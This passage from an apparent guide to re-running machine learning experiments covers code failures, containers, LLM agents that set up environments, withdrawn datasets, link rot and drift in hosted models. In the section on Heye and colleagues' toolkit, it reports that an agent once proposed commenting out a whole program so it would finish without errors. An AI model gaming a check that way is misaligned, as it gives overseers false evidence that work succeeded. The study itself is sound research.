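The 1,149 papers are 9% of those accepted, but we can't treat 9% as a failure rate, because a repository that nobody uses collects no issues, and a user who fixes a problem alone may never report it. Li and colleagues also left out repositories with more than 100 issues, to limit the number of requests to GitHub. The issues are therefore much better evidence of what kinds of problems users meet than of how many papers have problems.

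Li and colleagues tested whether AI agents could predict the issues by reading the paper and the code without running anything. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, listed up to ten suspected problems per paper. For 89.7% of ICLR 2026 papers, at least one of these was related to a reported issue, and for 59.7%, at least one was essentially the same problem. The agent identified essentially the same problem for 25.4% of individual issues. It was best at finding wrong setups and immediate crashes, and worse at finding late crashes and wrong numbers, which often appear only when someone runs the code. At about $1.26 per paper, this is a cheap first pass before the small test.

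Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3.5%. They took 150 issues that the authors had since fixed, gave the agent the repaired code and counted how often it still reported the old problem. This doesn't measure how often the agent invents other problems. A manual review of 89 papers is more informative on this point. In each paper, the agent's top suspicion differed from the single reported issue, but all 89 suspicions had concrete support in the files.

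### Common failures and their repairs

No study ranks the failures of machine learning code by frequency, so the best guide is the set of repairs that Muttakin and colleagues made to software engineering packages. They changed the environment for 57 of the 100 packages, the commands for 31, the source code for 22, the file layout for 16 and the configuration files for six. Some packages needed more than one kind of repair.

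| Failure | How it shows | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unpinned libraries | A crash on starting, an unknown function, or a slightly different result | Install versions from the time of the commit and record them |
| Wrong or incomplete command | An error about an option, or a run with the wrong settings | Match every setting to the paper |
| Hard-coded path | "File not found", with a folder from the author's computer | Replace it with a local folder |
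| Missing file | "File not found", a dead link, or an undefined variable | Search older commits, ask the authors, or rebuild the file |
| Missing baseline, preprocessing or tuning code | No error, because there is nothing to run | Find the original code or reimplement it |

**Libraries.** If authors list a library without a version number, leaving it "unpinned", the installer fetches the newest version, which may no longer have a function that the code calls. Among the 57 packages with environment repairs, 26 had version conflicts and 25 lacked a library. In one case, circular dependencies among Python libraries took nearly ten hours to resolve. Authors can prevent most of these problems by running "pip freeze", which lists every installed library with its version.

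Such omissions also have a cumulative effect. Of the packages that listed their system, libraries and version numbers, 78.8% ran in full, compared with only 8% of those that listed none of the three.

A mistake in a command can produce an error message that seems unrelated to it. Muttakin and colleagues spent five hours on a "division by zero" error before they found that the command for starting the container lacked the option that gives it access to the GPU. A wrong setting that causes no error is worse, because the run finishes and the checker may blame the paper for the result.

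Muttakin and colleagues did not count hard-coded paths separately, because they fixed such paths in commands, source code and configuration files alike. Hard-coded paths are the easiest failure to repair automatically. The repair program used by Trisovic and colleagues removed every error caused by R's command for setting the working directory. This often uncovered a later error, so fixing paths alone did not always get a file to run.

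**Missing files.** Only 15% of the packages with missing data, scripts or configuration files ran in full. These ran because a container held the missing files or the team could rebuild them from clues. Files were also missing when *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (2019) tried the demonstrations of some of the most popular AI repositories of 2018. Three gave the expected results, but Google Drive's restrictions prevented the download of the dataset for a fourth.

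**Missing parts of the experiment.** *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) compared 56 deep learning papers with their repositories. About two thirds of the papers shared code for the proposed model. Most lacked other essential parts, such as code for the comparison methods, for preparing the data or for choosing the settings. Muttakin and colleagues ran what the authors had released, so their counts give little information about missing parts.

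If the target is a win over a baseline and the release omits the baseline code, the checker can run only half of the comparison. The baseline may have its own public release, but running it with default settings can make the baseline look weaker than it is. Missing preprocessing code affects every number in the paper. If the checker writes either missing part, the check is no longer a pure re-execution, and the checker should report which parts are new.

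Packages with good instructions fail less often in these ways. Muttakin and colleagues checked packages for a project overview, system requirements, installation steps, commands and a way to check the results. Packages with all five ran in 85.7% of cases, and packages with none never ran. Authors who write thorough instructions probably also write cleaner code, so adding a better readme to a poor package might help less than these figures suggest.

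### When the code runs but the number is wrong

Of the 40 packages that Muttakin and colleagues ran in full, 14 matched the published results, 12 gave different output and two gave none. The team could not compare the output of the other 12 with the published results, often because nothing explained which file or figure corresponded to which result. Reporting only that "40% ran", or counting the 12 unclear cases as failures, would hide these differences.

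Trisovic and colleagues made a much smaller comparison, using three R packages picked at random from the 127 in which every file had run. The first gave almost identical results, apart from some decimal digits in one of its three studies. The second printed its correlation coefficients but could not save the plot, and the third printed its estimates but did not draw its figures. Three packages are too few to support their suggestion that successful execution may be a good sign of reproducibility, and the larger ICSE sample is evidence against it.

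A checker whose result doesn't match the paper's should first compare the configuration that actually ran with the one in the paper. Training programs often default to settings for a quick demonstration, and the authors may have used different ones for their main table. The checker should then check the weights, the version of the data and the evaluation script, and whether a library has changed a default since publication. Extra seeds take more computing time and won't explain a gap caused by the wrong weights, so they should wait until after these checks.

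A matching number can also be misleading if it comes from one of the scripts that Dong and colleagues warn about, which only print saved results. Releasing such a script is not necessarily dishonest, because authors often separate the slow experiment from the program that formats the table, and a script that rebuilds a figure from saved data is useful.

Many evaluation programs save their output and skip the evaluation on later runs if the file already exists. If the authors uploaded their output files with the code, a checker can run the correct command and unknowingly get the authors' numbers back without evaluating anything.

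A few quick tests expose this:

- Move all saved results out of the repository and run the command again. A script that only prints them will crash.
- Evaluate the model on the first 1,000 test images instead of all 10,000. The accuracy should normally change a little.
- Compare the running time with the paper. An experiment that took the authors six hours on a GPU should not finish in four seconds.

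A rerun can confirm more when it starts from an earlier step in the calculation. Rebuilding a table from saved accuracies confirms only that the authors copied their numbers correctly. If the repository includes the classifier's prediction for each image, the checker can count the correct ones and confirm the 98.7%, but not that the released model made those predictions. To confirm that, the checker has to load the model's weights and run it on the images again.

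## Containers and what they leave unfixed

Authors can spare others many of these repairs by packaging the software environment with the code, usually in a container. But old containers are often hard to rebuild, and even a perfectly preserved one leaves out parts of the experiment. Some researchers have overstated what containers can do. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026), which reviews the literature on Docker, the most popular container software, quotes a claim that Docker "guarantees full computational reproducibility".

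### How an image is built and run

A container image is a read-only snapshot of a file system, with an operating system's libraries, a programming language, its packages and usually the authors' code. A container is a program running from that snapshot, cut off from the other programs on the machine. For the digit classifier, the steps are as follows:

1. The authors write a Dockerfile, a short text file with the build instructions. Its first line names a base image, such as a small Linux system with Python installed.
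2. Docker carries out the remaining instructions in order, for example installing libraries and copying in the evaluation script. It saves each set of changed files as a layer.
3. Docker computes a hash of the finished image, a long number that changes if a single byte changes. This number is the image's digest. An image can also have a tag, such as "latest", which its publisher can move to a different image at any time.
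4. The checker downloads the image and starts it with one command. Docker stacks the layers into one file system and runs the script inside it.

The checker gets the authors' exact libraries this way without installing any of them. The rest of the experiment depends on the checker's machine or on other people's servers:

| Part of the experiment | In the image? | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
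| System libraries, Python and its packages | Yes | Nothing, as long as the checker uses the same image |
| Code, weights and test images | Only if the authors copied them in | Anything the program downloads when it runs |
| Operating system kernel and GPU driver | No | Both come from the checker's machine |
| Processor and GPU | No | Rounding, speed and memory |
| A model on a company's server | No | The company can alter or withdraw it |

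GPUs cause the most trouble for containers. A container image includes Nvidia's CUDA libraries but uses the host machine's GPU driver. If the driver is older than the libraries require, the program may not start. A newer driver usually works with old libraries, but libraries compiled before a GPU came out may contain no code for it, so an image from 2019 can fail on a GPU from 2024.

### Sharing a recipe or sharing an image

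Authors can share the Dockerfile, the finished image, or both. A Dockerfile contains only the instructions for building an image, though some of the articles that Malka and colleagues reviewed treat the two as equivalent. It takes up a few kilobytes and anyone can read and edit it, but its instructions may fetch different software each time someone follows them. A finished image keeps the exact software, but it often takes up several gigabytes, is hard to inspect, and has to be stored somewhere. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that their authors had uploaded in 2023 and could still retrieve only 1,541 (43%).

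Guilloteau, Ciorba and colleagues (2024) examined the artifacts of five systems conferences held in 2023 in *Longevity of Artifacts in Leading Parallel and Distributed Systems Conferences*. Only 20% of the artifacts used containers, and the researchers judged that just 56% of those might be reusable. They distinguish Docker Hub, the usual source of images, from long-term archives such as Zenodo.

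### How well recipes age

Three large studies rebuilt images from Dockerfiles on GitHub. Shabani, Alian and colleagues (2024), in *Dockerfile Flakiness*, built 18,055 projects, then rebuilt the successful ones 32 times between April and December 2023. Malka and colleagues repeated 5,298 builds less than two years after they had succeeded in 2023. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built images from 2,000 repositories twice in a row to see whether the two copies were identical.

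| Study | Built successfully | Comparison between builds |
|---|---|---|
| Shabani and colleagues | 45% at the first attempt | 9.8% of those failed at least once in nine months |
| Malka and colleagues | 72% of recipes that had worked in 2023 | No image had its original digest |
| Solarin | 56% | 2.7% of those gave identical images |

The 72% is the best estimate of decay, because every recipe in that sample had once worked. The 45% and 56% also reflect recipes that may never have worked outside the authors' own setup. Shabani and colleagues excluded failures they traced to Docker's servers or to the project's own code, so a checker would have met more failures than the 9.8% reflects, though some of the excluded failures were temporary and a retry would have fixed them.

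Requiring identical image digests is too strict for most machine learning checks. Each build writes new timestamps into the image, which changes the digest even if the software is the same. When Solarin fixed the timestamps, the share of identical pairs rose from 2.7% to 21.3%. Most of the others still differed in details such as installation logs (43%) or caches (37%), which would rarely affect a model's accuracy.

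Rebuilding a container image often changes the package versions inside it. Malka and colleagues compared the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the originals. Only 70 images had exactly the same versions, and in half of the images at least 22.6% of the packages had changed. Many of the changes were small. In 271 images, every package kept at least its major and minor version numbers (the 3.12 in 3.12.1).

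The software a Dockerfile installs can begin to change within weeks. For *Longitudinal Study of Software Environments Produced by Dockerfiles from Research Artifacts*, Guilloteau, Waehren and Ciorba (2025) rebuilt five research artifacts at the start of every month. After ten months, about 12% to 28% of the software had changed. Of 29 Python packages, only 13 still had their original version after three months. The sample is tiny, but two people who build the same Dockerfile a month apart can't assume they have the same environment.

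### A recipe that breaks and one that holds

The digit classifier's authors might write this Dockerfile:

```
FROM python:latest
RUN pip install torch numpy
COPY . .
RUN python download_weights.py
CMD ["python", "evaluate.py"]
```

It works on the day they write it. A year later, "latest" refers to a newer version of Python, the installer fetches newer versions of both libraries, and the weights may have moved. A safer version looks like this, with the digest shortened:

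```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:7d1c...
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.lock
COPY . .
RUN sha256sum --check weights.sha256
CMD ["python", "evaluate.py"]
```

The digest in the first line identifies one base image. The lock file lists every library with its version and hash, including the libraries that other libraries need, and the installer rejects any file with a different hash. The authors put the weights in the project folder and in a long-term archive, and the fifth line stops the build if the weights file is not the one they used.

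Shabani and colleagues describe a container recipe that broke because of a floating tag. The tag pointed to the latest version of Alpine, a small Linux system, and the recipe installed Python packages with pip. The build failed after Alpine adopted a rule against installing packages directly into the system's copy of Python, although nobody had edited the recipe.

Pinning only some parts of a build is not enough to make it reproducible. Solarin's example of a reproducible recipe fixes the base image by its digest and installs version 3.0.0 of Flask, a tool for web applications. It does not fix the versions of the other libraries that Flask installs, so two builds on the same day match but a build next year may not. In a case from Shabani and colleagues, a pinned old version of the base image for the Go language became incompatible with other software in the build.

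Partial pinning may help explain why Malka and colleagues found so little benefit from common advice on writing Dockerfiles. The recommended practices they checked together explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image still built. One of these practices is to give the base image a tag, and "python:3.12" meets that rule even though its contents change with every update. The expert-written recipes for Docker's official images did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building.

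Even the safer recipe depends on Docker Hub and Python's package index keeping old files. Missing base images seem to be a minor problem so far, since Malka and colleagues attribute only 43 of their 1,462 failed builds to them. Authors can remove the risk by saving the finished image as a file and archiving it with the recipe, so that others can run the image and read how it was made.

System packages need separate handling because Linux distributions often remove old versions from their main servers. Authors can choose a base image that already has the packages or install them from a dated snapshot. They can also use Nix, a package manager whose recipes specify every input exactly. Nix can also produce images that run in Docker. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) rebuilt packages from 29 snapshots of the Nix collection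 taken between 2015 and 2024, and nearly all still built.

### Code that organisers run on hidden data

Container recipes and images let others repeat an experiment, but the authors had the test data while they were developing the method. Some competitions avoid this by having entrants submit code, which the organisers run on data the entrants never see.

CodaLab, an open-source competition platform, can run entrants' code on its own server. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) includes a plan for a contest in which entrants upload a program, and the CodaLab server runs it on ten hidden datasets with a limit of 10 GPU-hours and posts the score on a public leaderboard. In the MetaDL challenge at the AAAI 2021 conference, every entry ran for two hours on identical virtual machines with four GPUs each, according to *Advances in MetaDL* (2022).

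Other contests on the same platform only collect predictions. In the competitions that *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reviews, entrants ran their models on their own hardware and uploaded the results. The organisers withheld the correct labels, but entrants had the test images. An entrant could therefore label the images by hand, train on them, or use far more computing power than others. The competition described in *NeurIPS Competition Instructions and Guide* (2022) also planned to collect predictions, but required entrants to submit their code so that the organisers could check for cheating.

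When challenge organisers run submitted code on hidden data, entrants cannot hand-label the test set or train on it, and every entry runs on the same hardware. The organisers also know that the submitted code produced the ranked result, as *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) points out. By contrast, someone checking a shipped container image has to run the program to find out whether it gives the published number.

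Entrants can still adapt to hidden data by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scores best. Organisers limit the number of attempts, but in the image competitions they saw some evidence that people used multiple accounts to get around the limit. If the submitted program contains only the finished model, nobody can check how the entrant trained it. Outsiders cannot repeat the test unless the organisers later release the data.

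### Code Ocean capsules

Several journals use Code Ocean, a commercial platform, so that reviewers can run an author's code without setting it up themselves. The platform stores each project as a "capsule", which *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (2025) describes as a bundle of code, data, metadata and a computing environment defined by a Dockerfile. The author prepares the capsule, and Code Ocean gives the journal's editors a private copy to pass on to reviewers, who can run it in a web browser. A published capsule has its own permanent identifier, so other papers can cite it. Since Springer Nature extended its agreement with Code Ocean in 2022, authors at some Nature journals have been able to share code this way when submitting a paper (*Extension of partnership with Code Ocean will help Springer Nature authors*, 2022).

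Code Ocean's capsules suit small analyses better than large training runs. The company warns that its platform may not be a good fit for code that needs specialised hardware. It accepts analyses that take days, but users have a limited quota of computing time. Its help page *What if my capsule takes a very long time to run* suggests letting readers start from intermediate results, which saves time but leaves the earlier steps unchecked.

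Code Ocean's *Compute Capsules* advertises that "Whatever runs today will always run in the future." That promise is more plausible for a stored image than for a recipe, but it also depends on the company keeping the image and machines that can run it. *Advancing computational reproducibility in the Dataverse data repository platform* (2020) notes that such platforms, unlike data repositories, make no commitment to archive research materials. Readers can download a capsule and run it elsewhere, but rebuilding the image from its Dockerfile is subject to the same decay as any other recipe.

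### Building environments with language models

Many authors provide no container, so the checker has to build one. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this for published security papers that use machine learning. An earlier team had spent more than eight person-years trying to run the papers' code by hand, so Heye and colleagues could compare the models' results with human verdicts.

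Their toolkit first tries to screen out papers whose code is unlikely to run. A small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, reads the paper and the readme, and the toolkit computes a score from the model's internal activations. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini then receives the paper and code inside a fresh container. It issues commands to install and run the software, reads the error messages and tries again. The result is either a working container or a log of what went wrong. Converted from percentages to papers, the results were:

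| Test | Papers | Runnable according to people | Runnable according to the tool | Runnable according to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 130 | 56 | 124 | 53 |
| Agent | 311 | 82 | 69 | 23 |
| Screening and agent together | 126 | 33 | 20 | 9 |

The screening discarded only six of 130 papers, three of which were runnable, so it saved very little work. Heye and colleagues emphasise that it kept almost 95% of the runnable papers, but it kept about the same share of all the papers.

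The agent got 23 (28%) of the 82 runnable artifacts working. It also reported success on 46 papers whose code people had not managed to run. Some of these successes may be real, but in one trial the agent proposed commenting out an entire program so it would finish without errors. Heye and colleagues changed the prompts to prevent this. A checker who uses such an agent should still confirm that the program produces the target result.

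The two stages together matched the human verdicts for 72.2% of papers. A tool that rejected every paper would have scored 73.8%, because 93 of the 126 papers were not runnable. Heye and colleagues' table implies that the pipeline wrongly rejected 24 of the 126 papers, or 19%, although they write that it wrongly rejected only about 7%. The toolkit is therefore more useful for preparing containers than for deciding which papers to discard.

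Some failures came from the test setup, which had no graphical desktop or specialised hardware. The models were also small and already dated by 2026, so the 28% is a poor guide to what newer agents can do. Running the agent in a container also helps protect the checker's machine from faulty or malicious code. Heye and colleagues caution that this protection may be weaker when the container has access to a GPU or other devices.

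## Datasets and hosted models that disappear or change

A container can hold an exact copy of the software, but many experiments also depend on a dataset stored elsewhere or on a model that runs only on a company's servers. Curators sometimes withdraw a whole dataset, and datasets that consist of web links lose items as pages go offline, a process called link rot. Anyone who checks the files can see these losses, but data drift, a change in a dataset's content under an unchanged name, is harder to notice because everything still downloads and runs. Hosted models can change in the same way.

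### Withdrawn datasets

Two popular datasets for recognising people went offline in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had more than 10 million images of about 100,000 people. DukeMTMC had more than 2 million video frames of about 2,000 students, whom researchers at Duke University had recorded with eight cameras on one day in 2014. According to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the university's ethics board had approved recordings in a defined indoor space, with access only on request. The team instead recorded outdoors and put the data on a public website. Users of the data included Chinese companies that supplied police with facial recognition software.

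*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that Tiny Images, a dataset of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel pictures, was withdrawn because of offensive labels. The dataset's creators removed the whole set because, they argued, nobody could find every bad example among so many tiny pictures. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books for training language models, went offline in 2023 after a copyright complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

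LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions, was taken offline in December 2023 after researcher David Thiel found that it included links to child sexual abuse material. Its developers released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Researchers can't exactly repeat an experiment on the original by training on the cleaned version, but reproducing an image model's results would never justify circulating the links to abuse material again.

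Privacy concerns may force more datasets to be removed. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 12.8 million items from DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links. They found images of credit cards, passports and birth certificates, and estimated that the full set includes at least 136,000 images of résumés. Oregon's privacy law, for example, lets residents have their personal data deleted, though it exempts much information that is already public. Protecting someone whose passport is in a training set matters more than letting a researcher reproduce an accuracy figure.

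However, researchers often keep using a dataset after it is withdrawn. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) read nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, a third face dataset or their derivatives (datasets and models that others had built from them). In a sample of about a fifth of the papers for each dataset, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals. This scales up to roughly 270 and 365 uses. The real numbers are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues did not know of every derivative.

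After Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, the original dataset was still available from two archives, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but they found two derived datasets that contained its images. They partly blame poor communication for the continued use of the data. MS-Celeb-1M's website held only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but the explanation did not appear in official channels.

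When a dataset page is dead, a checker should find out why before looking for another copy. If the server has failed, a copy from the authors with a matching checksum (a published hash of the file that others can use to verify their copies) solves the problem. If the curators withdrew the data for ethical or legal reasons, the checker should record that the re-execution could not be attempted, not that it failed. An unofficial copy may also differ from the original. For example, five of the MS-Celeb-1M derivatives are cleaned versions, often with far fewer images.

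Some critics of these datasets still oppose closing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an earlier LAION collection, says that closing a dataset after such an audit is often "a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems. Outsiders also can no longer study data that has already shaped working systems. Less harmful data can stay public for limited uses. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of the Boston house prices dataset, which remains available so that people can trace old results and study its social bias, with advice not to use it for anything else. That would not be acceptable for abuse images or for faces that people never agreed to share.

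### Datasets that consist of links

Curators often publish web addresses instead of images because they don't own the copyright. Everyone who wants the dataset has to download each image from its original site, and some of those sites have since closed or started to block automated downloads. Researchers have reported these losses:

- **Conceptual Captions (2018):** the copy used for *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) had 2.8 million of the 3.3 million images, a loss of about 15%.
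- **LAION-400M (2021):** the download for *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) had 377 million images, about 6% short.
- **LAION-5B (2022):** about 10% of links were dead in the experiments for *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023).
- **DataComp-1B (2023):** the team behind *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) had valid links for 1.12 billion of 1.39 billion entries, a loss of about 19%.
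- **CommonPool (2023):** Hong and colleagues could not download 21.4% of their sample in April 2025.
- **DataComp again:** a large crawl for *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) had failed on 23.9% of the addresses it tried by 3 April 2026.

The last crawl yielded usable images for only 39.6% of addresses, but most of the additional loss came from a rule that discarded small images, so the missing 60% overstates link rot.

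These figures come from different datasets and download settings, so they don't form a decay curve. The oldest dataset lost less than the DataComp sets did in two years. Even for the same 128 million links, one team obtained 110 million images and another, whose paper appeared a year later, obtained 119 million. Retrying failed downloads may matter as much as the age of the dataset. Refusals by websites explain only part of the loss. In Hong and colleagues' sample, lack of permission caused 19% of the download failures.

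A link can also return the wrong content. A server may send an error page that the downloader saves as an image, and the new owner of an expired domain can put different pictures there. CommonPool's table includes a hash for each image, so a checker can compare the downloaded file with the curators' copy. A mismatch doesn't always mean the picture is different, since the website may have recompressed the same photograph.

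A checker needs to compare lists of identifiers as well as file counts, because two copies of a dataset can have the same number of files but different contents. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of a dataset of disaster photographs with a downloader that replaced every dead link with another from the remaining 1.7 million until it had exactly 100,000 images. This is sensible for making a training set, but anyone who repeats the procedure later will get 100,000 partly different images.

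Researchers have often shared collections of tweets as lists of identification numbers, which others use to download the text. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, downloaded 30 such collections from 2012 to 2016, with more than 147 million tweets. The older a collection was, the smaller the share he could still retrieve. The remaining text was still largely representative of the original, but the metadata became less so, partly because details such as follower counts kept changing. Someone checking a paper can therefore probably still test a method that classifies the text. But if the method uses the follower count of a tweet's author to predict whether the tweet will spread, the new count may include people who followed because it spread, which would make the prediction look better than it should.

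A tweet can also become unavailable without anyone deleting it. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) attributes 56.3% of missing tweets to deletion and 43.7% to accounts that had become protected, whose tweets only approved followers can read. In both cases the user may have wanted the tweet out of public view, which is a reason not to simply share the saved text.

### What a 10% loss does to a comparison

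Missing training images usually lower accuracy a little. This drop can reverse a comparison if the checker retrains the new method but copies the baseline's accuracy from the paper.

*Filter Like You Test* (2025) measures the effect of missing images on DataComp, a benchmark in which everyone starts with the same pool of images and tries to select the subset that trains the best model. The researchers could download only 119 million of the 128 million images in one pool, 7% fewer. They then retrained models on the subsets that earlier researchers had selected, without the missing images, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

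| Selection method | Published accuracy | Original pool | Accuracy after retraining with 119 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN | 37.1% | 128 million | 36.7% |
| DFN + NegCLIPLoss | 37.5% | 128 million | 37.1% |
| HYPE + DFN | 38.2% | 116 million | 37.2% |

Suppose a paper claims that adding NegCLIPLoss to DFN raises accuracy by 0.4 points. A checker who retrains only the combined method gets 37.1%, the published accuracy of DFN alone, so the gain disappears. When the checker retrains both methods, the combined one again leads by 0.4 points.

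For a 10% loss, we can extrapolate by assuming that each halving of the pool costs the same number of points. The expected drop is then

0.4 × log(1/0.90) / log(128/119) ≈ 0.6 points.

The combined method would score about 36.9%, 0.2 points below the published baseline, so a real improvement would look like a small loss. The retrained baseline would score about 36.5%, so the combined method would again lead by 0.4 points.

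This estimate is rough because the 0.4-point drop could include chance variation between training runs. Pool size also can't explain all the differences. *Filter Like You Test* names it as the apparent main cause, yet HYPE + DFN lost a full point even though the new pool was slightly larger than the original. Its lead over DFN shrank from 1.1 points to 0.5, so retraining both methods does not always restore the published gap. Missing images may also hurt one method more than another, for instance if it prefers images from a site that now blocks downloads.

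A checker can count how many of each method's selected images are missing. To directly estimate how sensitive the result is to missing images, the checker can drop another random 10% of the remaining images and retrain, though this takes more compute. If accuracy barely changes, missing images are a poor explanation for a large accuracy gap, unless the ones that vanished were unusual.

When test images disappear, a reproduced score may not be directly comparable to the published one. *CountCLIP* (2024), a reproduction of a method for teaching a model to count objects, reported that at least 30 of the 540 images in the CountBench test set were missing. The original authors still had the images but said that company policy prevented them from sharing them. With 30 images missing, a model that had classified 324 of the 540 correctly (60%) could score anywhere from 57.6% to 63.5% on the remaining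 510, depending on how many of the missing images it had classified correctly. If the original authors release their model's prediction for each image, the checker can recompute the published score on the same 510.

### Dead code links and the closure of Papers with Code

Links to code and data in papers also stop working over time. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) tested these links automatically and found problems with about 15% of links from 2011 and under 5% of links from 2021. The test checked whether the server responded properly, so a repository that still opens but was already empty at publication would pass. It also counted links whose target had moved, though a reader can sometimes find the new location by searching.

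Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018, made those searches much easier. It linked papers to their code, including other people's implementations, and ranked published results for each task. Facebook's AI group took it over in 2019 and promised to keep it neutral, open and free. Facebook, by then called Meta, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site competing to replace it, gives the date as the 24th or 25th in *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*.

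López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, list historical rankings and links to independent implementations among the losses, and say that people cannot recover everything. The rankings showed which result was best when a paper claimed to beat it. CodeSOTA still directs readers to an archive of this history, so part of it survives.

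Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, said it would continue the work of Papers with Code, but López-Moreno and colleagues point out that the company required models to be on its own platform and work with its evaluation tools. In May 2026, a member of the company's open-source team relaunched Papers with Code under its old name. The new version accepts GitHub projects and blog posts as well as papers, and had about 3,000 results after a week (Niels, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that journals and conference proceedings should keep verification records themselves, because a company's priorities can change.

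### Changes behind an unchanged name

The copy of the Iris dataset included with the Python library scikit-learn changed in 2018, when the library's developers corrected the measurements of two of its 150 flowers. According to the library's documentation, this copy now differs from the one in the UCI dataset repository. The same line of code therefore loads different data before and after the update. When accuracy is measured on all 150 flowers, one changed prediction moves it by 0.67 percentage points.

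Two teams with the same list of CommonPool links can train on different pictures, because the dataset's download program blurs detected faces unless the user turns this off. Hugging Face also connects the dataset to a tool that lets people find and remove their own information. If those removals reach the hosted list, its content depends on the download date.

Corrections to a benchmark can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the task description included the correct repair in 4.3% of the tasks (about 13 of 300) in SWE-bench Lite, which tests whether models can repair software. A model that solved 120 of the 300 tasks scores 40%. Removing those 13 tasks would lower its score to 37.3% if it had solved all of them, or raise it to 41.8% if it had solved none. Anyone checking a published score has to know which version of the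 benchmark was used, and can score saved answers against both versions to see whether the correction explains a difference in results.

Companies can update a hosted commercial model at any time, and outsiders usually cannot keep a copy. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on this task. The paper attributes part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning.

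*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The provider can point that name at a new version without telling the user.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how several chatbots scored presidential actions over 25 days. Scores from Gemini and from Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that usually separated them from other models on a single day. Mistral's scores moved by 1.0 point because its system changed during the study. The chatbots could search the web in the weeks before an election, so new information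 may explain some of the movement. Web search also makes the study harder to repeat, because nobody can later restore the results the chatbots saw.

To detect a change in a hosted model, a checker needs to know how often the model's answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of repeats, depending on the model. If a paper's authors saved the answers to 200 test questions, then at a 7% rate about 14 answers would differ on a rerun, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 7 or more than 21 differences. Sixty differences would be strong evidence that the model or its settings had changed. Fourteen would not prove that the model is the same, because an update can leave those answers unchanged and still affect the task in the paper.

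Companies also retire models altogether. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early code-writing model that many papers had used (not the later agent of the same name). After complaints, it kept access open for researchers through an application programme. Once a model is gone, a checker can still re-score any outputs the authors saved but cannot generate new ones.

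### Remedies and their limits

A checksum is easy to compute and can show that a file has changed, but somebody has to keep the old version for anyone to recover it. Hugging Face stores datasets as a series of revisions, much as GitHub does with code, so authors can cite the exact one they used. The dataset's owner can still delete the whole repository. Peng and colleagues found that it is often unclear which dataset a paper used, and versioning does not solve that problem.

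**Archived copies.** An archive with a permanent identifier works well if the curators have the right to distribute the data. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) store the images themselves, which they understand to be in the public domain. When they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset the same size, but anyone re-running an earlier experiment still needs the version from before the replacement. Images under Creative Commons licences can also be shared, but according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), they rarely have the captions that an image generator needs for training, so somebody has to write or generate them.

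Many datasets have a datasheet, a document about how the curators collected the data and what it contains, where curators can also record the date of each removal, the reason for it and the number of items removed. For withdrawn datasets, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes keeping a page at the permanent identifier with the original description and an explanation of the withdrawal. Such a page would have helped people who found only filler text at MS-Celeb-1M's old address. Records of removals should not list the removed links if they lead to abuse images or private documents.

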